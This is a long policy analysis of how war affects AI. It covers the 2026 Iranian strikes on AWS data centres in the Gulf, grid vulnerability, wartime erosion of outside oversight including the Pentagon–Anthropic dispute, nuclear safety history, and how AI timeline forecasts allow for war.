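The best-documented wartime attacks on data centres happened in the war that the United States and Israel began with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computers and storage to other organisations. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and in some places water used to fight fires did further damage.

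AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, so a region can survive the loss of one zone. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Computing, storage and database services failed, and a ride-hailing company, payment firms and several large banks reported disruption. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) cautioned that the cause of the bank outages was unclear. Reuters later cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the AWS failures had affected some banking operations.

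At first AWS estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day, and warned that full recovery would take much longer. In April it lost a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region there went offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", AWS wrote in its update, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then because AWS had advised it after the first strike. AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

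Iran attacked again before the repairs were finished. According to Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles on 21 July. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* reports that Bloomberg compared the Guards' photographs with European satellite images, and that an analyst confirmed damage at two sites but could not tell how extensive it was. The American government had asked two commercial satellite companies to restrict their more detailed images of the region.

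Iran said it had targeted Amazon because the company provides computing to the American military. AWS declined to comment on the claim in March, but Amazon does hold Pentagon cloud contracts, as do Google, Microsoft and Oracle. By August, Iran and the United States had together attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran, according to CNN reporting in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). A developer that rents data centre space from a company that also serves an army could therefore lose its computers in an attack made for reasons unrelated to AI.

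### What the strikes changed for AI campuses

The war changed plans for AI in the Gulf more than it stopped construction. The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building with American partners. In September, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates was revising them (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

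Work continued on the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, although Iran's armed forces had named it as a target in an April video. In late October the builders still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that construction had generally continued across more than $100 billion of projects in the region, despite higher insurance costs and some delays from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Oracle was adding data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but an executive told The National that the company was reluctant to say where they all were (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

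Companies had already committed billions, so they had strong reasons to sound confident. New commitments are a better test of their confidence, and these have been mixed. Microsoft announced a further $2 billion for the region in September, but Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment.

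The case is good evidence that cheap drones can disable large data centres and that repairs can take more than half a year during a war. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the damaged buildings held ordinary cloud services and no frontier developer is known to have lost a training run in them. Cloud customers could move to another region, but a training run may need tens of thousands of chips working together, and a developer that lost them might not find another free cluster of that size. However, engineers regularly save copies of the weights during training, so a developer with copies elsewhere would lose days of work rather than the whole model.

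The Gulf also has only a small share of the world's AI compute. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, which is much harder for Iran to reach. In a war with China or Russia, longer-range missiles, cyberattacks and sabotage could reach the places where developers train most of their models.

### Power, and fighting at home

An attacker can stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity. In the spring of 2024, Russian missiles and drones destroyed or disabled about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, equal to roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. AI campuses are vulnerable to such attacks because they need so much electricity in one place. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand. Backup generators usually have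 fuel for only a few days, and manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver a large transformer.

Electricity is probably also the weakest point in a civil war, because rebels could attack the grid even if chips kept arriving from Taiwan. In 2013 gunmen with rifles disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, in Silicon Valley. The operator rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but repairs took almost a month. In 2022 gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. A grid can recover from one such attack, but months of attacks in a country where repair crews could not travel safely would be much harder to withstand.

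### Whether less compute would make AI safer

Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might see a chip shortage as useful. Developers would train fewer large models, alignment researchers would have longer to study existing ones, and evaluators could catch up on tests they now have to finish in days. The shortage would also be harder for any one company to evade than a voluntary pause. In the first 90% case above, the war would set compute back by about a year and a half, or perhaps eight months once better methods are included.

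The benefit depends on who gets the remaining chips. Governments at war usually take scarce materials for the armed forces first. In February 1942, the United States stopped making civilian cars so factories could build weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that the military uses 5% of compute in peacetime and half of it in the war. After two peaceful years of doubling, it would have 5% of 4 units, or 0.2. After two years of war, it would have half of 1.3 units, or 0.65, more than three times as much. Military AI could therefore speed up even during a shortage that slowed all other AI work.

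If safety researchers kept a 5% share throughout, they would have 0.065 units instead of 0.2, but they would probably lose some of that share when chips were short and generals were asking for more. Much alignment research consists of experiments on large models, so extra months are less useful without compute. Some of the work, such as theory and close study of smaller models, needs fewer chips and would suffer less.

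The end of the war could bring a different danger, a sudden jump in computing power. If the fabs survived and in the third year delivered the 4 units they would have delivered without the war, the stock of chips would rise from 1.3 to 5.3, quadrupling in a year instead of doubling. Developers could also apply two years of improved methods to the new chips. Researchers call such a backlog an "overhang". A delay that ended this way would give people more time before the next big advance but less time to respond while it was happening. If the fabs were destroyed, compute would recover slowly and the overhang would be smaller.

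On balance, a chip shortage caused by war seems a poor way to gain time for safety work. It might still help if civilian institutions allocated the chips and kept alignment research and outside testing a high priority. War makes that less likely, and the size of the shortage alone isn't enough to predict whether it would happen.

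## What war does to safety rules and outside oversight

A country at war may keep its data centres running but lose many of the checks on the AI inside them. Premise 2 covers this outcome too. The evidence for it comes from emergency laws, a 2026 dispute between the American government and Anthropic, and the history of nuclear technology. War seems to weaken outside oversight more reliably than it weakens engineers' own safety work.

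### How safeguards weaken while development continues

A government at war can order a developer to hand over compute, supply a model without its usual refusals, or ignore a reporting rule that slows a release. Secrecy then makes the effects hard to see, because evaluators without security clearances cannot test a model inside a military system, and an employee who tells a journalist about a fault in that system may be committing a crime.

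War also makes delay more expensive. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%, and that such a failure would cost 100 units. More testing is worthwhile if

fall in chance of failure × loss from failure > monthly cost of delay × months

The left side is 8 units. If each month of delay does 1 unit of harm, the right side is 3, so the developer should test. If war raises the harm to 5 units a month, the right side is 15, and an official who cares just as much about safety would skip the test. But officials may count only their own side's losses. If the failure would also do 200 units of harm to civilians, the left side rises to 24, and testing is worthwhile even in the war. Outside overseers are the most likely to insist on counting the harm to civilians.

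Cooperation with foreign institutes is easy to lose. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An export control could stop such work unless the government granted a licence. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes controls that the Commerce Department reportedly placed on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted on 30 June. Even allies can lose access. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear-weapon research, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

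Officials may also accept more risk than they would in peacetime. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this is already happening, with talk of an arms race with China used to justify military AI that would fail ordinary safety engineering. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should estimate risks and leave democratic institutions to decide how much to accept. His example shows that people can set explicit limits during an arms race, though his limit was for civilian power stations, which the military was not pressing to open.

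### Emergency powers in the United States and China

American officials have several legal powers that they could use on a developer, and most of them do not require a declared war.

| Power | What it allows | Past use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders first, allocating materials, paying for new production, demanding information | Ventilators in 2020; reports on large AI training runs from 2023 | No general power to seize property |
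| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Sanctions, for example on Iran and Russia | Little reach over purely domestic business |
| Classification | Restricting government information to people with clearances | Military plans, intelligence, weapon designs | Does not cover a company's independent research, except on nuclear weapons |
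| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Withholding a patent and forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention | Thousands of orders in force, many on military technology | Normally starts with a patent application |

The Defense Production Act can strengthen oversight as well as weaken it. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act's power to collect information to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

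It is unclear whether the act could force a developer to remove a model's restrictions, and no court appears to have settled the question. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally refuse an order if it does not already supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms. A developer could argue that a model retrained to drop its refusals is a new product. The government could reply that it wants the existing model on different terms. The department can also direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise refuse.

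The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to do so. When war is under way or imminent, other laws let a president take over a plant that refuses to fill military orders. Congress wrote those laws with factories in mind, and it is uncertain whether they would cover model weights.

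The 1977 emergency powers could stop a developer from serving customers in a hostile country or taking money from foreign investors. They exempt most "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer might argue that openly published weights qualify.

Classification matters most once a developer adapts a model under a secret contract, because the government can then classify the test results too. Officials are not allowed to classify information merely to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment, but outsiders can seldom tell when they have done so. Secrecy orders on inventions are easier to avoid, because a developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents gives officials few opportunities to issue one. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption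 device, and withdrew it after he protested publicly.

China's government has wider powers. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows it to requisition civilian property and requires companies to help, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. Chinese courts are under the Communist Party's leadership, so a developer there would be unlikely to win a lawsuit against the defence ministry. China has less independent oversight in peacetime than the United States, so war would remove less of it there.

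### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

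Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The department argued that the military must decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Officials also feared that a model might refuse a task mid-operation and cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

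The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about the uses of AI than about who should decide on them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But an under secretary claimed that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception.

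On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The war with Iran began the next day. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, but he did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

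Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The statute in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. She found no sign that officials feared sabotage, because one of them had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a contract. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

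In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that this statute covers the risk that a supplier will "manipulate" its product, and that the majority required no proof of malice. According to quotations in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, while accepting that the company had "noble intentions". The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

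In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, saying it had to weigh one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's access to vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority excused the lack of advance procedure partly because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. This is direct evidence that war makes some judges more deferential. But Judge Lin ruled against the government during the same war, so the courts remained a check. Judges would probably defer more in a war with China.

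On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was close to replacing Claude in all its classified work.

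Anthropic has kept its two rules so far, but they no longer affect what the department does with other companies' models. By May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department is willing to accept limits much like Anthropic's from some suppliers, and their effect depends largely on who interprets them.

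Rules in a contract are also hard to enforce. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. Training a model to refuse is a stronger safeguard, but the appeals court counted it as manipulation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Developers that want military contracts therefore have a reason to train fewer refusals into their models.

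In this case the government could turn to other companies. In a larger war, a developer far ahead of the rest would have more bargaining power, but the government would also have more reason to compel it.

### What happened to nuclear safety

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, took some dangers seriously. Before the first test in July 1945, its physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Its doctors set limits on workers' exposure to radiation.

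Secrecy undermined some of this work. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a chain reaction, because the army had not told them what the uranium was for. Feynman persuaded officers to let him explain, and the plant changed its procedures. Nobody explained the danger to people outside the project. After the July test, the army told the press that an ammunition store had exploded, and it did not evacuate families living under the fallout.

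In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They predicted a nuclear arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see the secretary of war, and a panel of four senior project scientists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The panel may have been right, but Franck's group could not appeal to Congress or the press without revealing the bomb's existence, so they had no power to make anyone act on their advice.

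Scientists did not immediately become more careful when the war ended. In May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to keep a plutonium assembly from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation poisoning nine days later.

During the Cold War, the American military had to keep its nuclear weapons ready to use while preventing accidents. In January 1961, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had stopped one of them from exploding. Bombers continued to carry nuclear weapons on airborne alert until 1968, when one crashed in Greenland and spread plutonium over the ice.

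That year the Defense Department required that each new weapon have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over its life in normal conditions, and no more than a one-in-a-million chance in an accident such as a fire. So a military under great pressure can adopt a demanding safety rule. But many older weapons that fell short of the standard stayed in service for decades, partly because replacing them cost money and reduced readiness. One of them, a short-range missile that engineers had worried about since the 1970s, remained on alert bombers until 1990.

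The occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is the most encouraging case. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept inspectors there since September 2022. The plant's Russian managers sometimes kept them away from turbine halls and reactor roofs, and the inspectors could not order either army to stop fighting, but they could report publicly on the plant's condition. In autumn 2025 the plant went about a month without outside electricity, which it needs for cooling, and the agency arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair the power lines.

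Both governments belonged to the agency, and neither wanted a radiation leak. All six reactors were also shut down for most of the occupation, so letting inspectors in did little to weaken Russia's military position. Inspecting a frontier model in wartime use would be much riskier, because inspectors might learn its capabilities and weaknesses. No international agency has a comparable right to inspect AI models.

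### The argument that state control could improve safety

Wartime governments can take safety measures that private firms cannot. They can vet staff thoroughly, guard data centres with troops and stop researchers from publishing dangerous methods. They can also merge competing projects, so no company has to cut its testing short to beat another.

The US Navy is probably the best evidence that military control can work. It has run nuclear-powered ships since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, controlled the design of the reactors and the training of their crews, and was known for not tolerating shortcuts. The navy also had a strong reason to be careful, because a reactor failure could kill a submarine's crew and turn the public against the whole fleet.

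Central control may do less to reduce the dangers specific to AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an American government project to build advanced AI with continued private development under light regulation. They expect the government project to have better central safeguards and to limit the spread of dangerous abilities, and they rate the risk of misuse as low under it and high under private development. But they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and think a government project carries a greater risk of war. These ratings are the judgements of researchers who would prefer an international halt. They show that someone can accept the security argument without expecting state control to solve alignment.

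Wartime security also has a mixed record. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from nearly all Americans, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two of its physicists, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

War has also produced lasting safety institutions. In 1946 Congress transferred control of nuclear technology from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The 1947 trial of Nazi doctors produced the Nuremberg Code, which made voluntary consent the first condition of medical experiments on people. Both came after the fighting, when people could discuss openly what had happened. A new institution may also need outside criticism to work well. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics said it could not do both jobs properly.

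### Which safeguards depend on peace

Safeguards that help a government fight are the most likely to last through a war, and those that mainly protect other people or let outsiders object are much less likely to. The table assumes a foreign war in which the developer's home government stays in control. In a civil war, the developer could also face orders from rival authorities.

| Safeguard | Likely effect of war | Main reason |
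|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights from foreign spies | Stronger | The government wants it too |
| Training models to refuse the public help with weapons | Mostly lasts | It does not hinder the armed forces |
| Testing whether a model works reliably | Lasts, but may be shorter | Soldiers need reliable tools, but delay costs more |
| A developer's limits on military use | Weaker | The government can change suppliers or try compulsion |
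| Testing by government agencies | Lasts, but with less published | Testers have clearances but work for the user |
| Independent evaluation and press reporting | Much weaker | Secrecy removes access |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Limited to close allies | Export controls and distrust |
| Review by courts | Slower to restrain the government | Judges defer on military matters |

Some safeguards may not return when the war ends. Congress gave the Korean War power to requisition property an expiry date and let it lapse in 1953, the year of the armistice. But presidents can renew a national emergency every year, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years.

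## How forecasts of AI progress allow for war

Anyone who forecasts when very powerful AI will arrive has to assume something about war, because a war that cut off chips or closed laboratories could delay it by years. Some forecasters estimate the chance of such a delay and include it in their result. Others forecast only for a world in which nothing slows development, and leave readers to adjust for delays themselves. But forecasters often give a single probability or a wide range of dates without saying how much of the uncertainty comes from war.

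*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is still the fullest example of a forecast with a separate estimate for war. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, sets war aside by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The blogger Zvi leaves war implicit in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of an AI system able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that a collective decision to slow down would lengthen these timelines and that many other things could affect the pace, but he gives no figure for war.

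### A forecast with its own factor for war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI", because people also use "AGI" for systems that are less capable or more expensive.

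They listed ten things that must go right and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right. They also made estimates for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
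| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

A derailment is a shock that delays the milestone past the forecast date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay the milestone past that year. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment by war, so the table lists a 70% chance of avoiding it.

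Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the 40% mainly from other people's forecasts about Taiwan. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of deadly fighting between China and Taiwan within five years, which comes to 36% over fifteen years at a constant rate. In a survey of international-relations experts, about 8% predicted an attack in the coming year, and treating that share as the yearly probability of an attack produced a much higher figure, 71%. A yes-or-no survey cannot support that, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not rely on it much. They leaned towards about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then went up to 40% overall because they expected progress in AI to make war more likely. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would already be 37%, so the allowance for AI may be quite small.

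The 75% reflects their view that an invasion would cut the supply of AI chips for years. They also pointed out that AI researchers are concentrated around San Francisco and London, and that losing thousands of them to death, conscription or evacuation could set the field back by years. The remaining 25% covers limited wars and wars that start too late to matter.

Removing the war factor raises the result only from 0.4% to about 0.57%, because the five technical steps have already reduced the chance to about 1%. The factor makes a much bigger difference to the forecast of someone more confident about the technology.

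| Steps treated as certain | Chance by 2043 | Without the war factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.57% |
| Algorithms and fast learning | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and running costs | 10% | 15% |
| All five technical steps | 38% | 54% |

So as technical obstacles fall away, war and regulation account for more of the remaining doubt about the date.

### What has changed since 2023

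Some of the technical assumptions have held up poorly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it unlikely that AI would greatly speed up technological progress before it became transformative, mainly because steam engines, electricity and computers had each helped people improve those same technologies, yet the gains still took decades. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi points out in *AI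 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected that if transformative AGI came within twenty years, it would probably come near the end of that period. This timing matters more for the war factor, because it exposes development to nearly two decades of possible war. Lifland and colleagues now think AI that could replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

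Naam disputes such early dates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from internal data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. Automating white-collar work would also not meet the contest's definition, which includes physical work, so the doubts about robots still matter. Faster AI research does not by itself build power stations or chip fabs either, but a 46% chance of a large enough expansion in chips and power looks rather low given the recent growth in AI computing capacity.

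### Objections to the multiplication

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce an estimate that is too low. People seldom give any step a probability near 100%, and even ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. The steps may also overlap. A discovery that helped AI learn faster might also make it cheaper to run, and a war might cause the depression that the table lists separately. Someone estimating the tenth step has to imagine a world where the first nine have already succeeded, and can easily imagine today's world by mistake.

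Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this danger. Their example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by imagining six hurdles and giving him even odds at each. They reply that their steps do not depend on any particular technical route, that they adjusted each estimate to assume the earlier steps had succeeded, and that the same method gives 41% for 2100. The 2100 result shows that the method can produce a high number, but they could still have made the adjustments for 2043 incorrectly.

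The list also includes shocks that could slow AI but none that could speed it up. A race between governments, an investment boom or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI might bring the milestone forward. If each had a 5% chance of putting a world that was behind schedule back on course for 2043, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it would still be about 3%. Even those chances may be too high, because a world that was going to miss 2043 by decades would be hard to speed up enough. But the objection is especially strong for war, since a government that feared losing a war might start a crash programme to build AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have accepted that including such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

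A more specific objection is that an invasion of Taiwan might do less damage by then than it would today. The fifth step assumes that chip production has grown enormously, and many of the new fabs might be in other countries. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded in reply that today's distribution of fabs might have influenced them too much. How far their estimate should fall depends on where companies build the new fabs, because a massive expansion within Taiwan would leave the danger as great as before. The objection is also weaker for early dates, because if AI arrives in 2028, nearly all the chips behind it will have come from the present supply chain.

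### How the date changes the risk of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count wars that derail AI progress along the way, so a war can matter even if the five technical steps would not be complete until 2042. On this reading, the war factor is the share of worlds otherwise on course for transformative AGI by 2043 in which no war prevents it. That makes sense, but it means the factor depends heavily on when AI would have arrived in peacetime. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this, and advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce their derailment estimates substantially.

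With a constant yearly chance of war,

chance of derailment = (1 − e^(−rate × years)) × chance that a war delays the milestone past the date

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 75% chance that a war would derail AI progress. If the chance of war is 2% a year, the chance of derailment is then about 7% over 5 years and 25% over 20. The table also shows results for 0.4% a year, which is Clare's lower rate for great-power war, and for 2.7%, the constant rate that would match Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40% chance of war by 2042.

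| Yearly chance of war | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| 2.7% | 2% | 9% | 18% | 31% |

The highest rate covers more than great-power war, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop the chip fabs even if the United States stayed out. A constant rate may also be too simple, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect other governments to become alarmed as AGI gets close. If AGI comes sooner, some of the added danger of war should too.

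The 75% is even less fixed than the rate of war. Suppose a war delays AI by three years. AI would then miss a 2043 deadline if it would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but not if it would have arrived in 2032. A forecaster who expects AI in 2032 but is asked about 2043 therefore has two reasons to lower the forecast only slightly for war. There are fewer years in which a war could start before AI arrives, and there is a decade to recover if one does. Time to recover is also why the war factor for 2100 is 90% instead of 70%, although a longer period gives wars more chances to start. AI development could stop for decades and still finish by 2100, so only a war that did lasting damage would matter.

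### Forecasts that assume nothing slows AI down

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. The median forecasts were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These dates are for a world in which development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

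The forecasters had not always made that condition clear. An appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group's supplementary material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming no slowdown. They chose the condition because they thought a forecast that assumed no slowdowns was more informative than one that guessed how likely various slowdowns were. Their example of a slowdown is government intervention. They do not mention war, but a war that stopped chip deliveries would also break the condition.

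In November the group described its new forecasts as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Taken literally, this assumption rules out a pause or a regulation but not a war, since a war fought over something else, such as a border, would not be a deliberate attempt to slow AI. Even so, the forecasts probably don't account for war, because their dates come largely from extrapolating recent rates of AI progress, which would not reflect the effects of a kind of war that has not yet happened.

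To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to put the missing risks back. For war alone, a rough version is

chance by a date = chance by that date without a war × (1 − chance of derailment)

Lifland's August forecast gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, about 3.4 years ahead. Assuming a 2% chance of war each year and a 75% chance that a war would delay the milestone, the chance of such a delay is about 5%, which lowers the 50% to 47.5%. Kokotajlo's median is only 15 months ahead, so the same adjustment lowers the 50% to 49%. These corrections are slightly too large, because the milestone could arrive well before the forecast date, which would leave less time for war to delay it.

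The correction does not work for distant dates. Lifland also gave a 90% chance by October 2070, and the same method would cut that to about 50%. But a war in 2035 would leave 35 years for recovery, so the 75% chance of delay is far too high. With the 10% chance of derailment that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use for 2100, the corrected forecast would be 81%.

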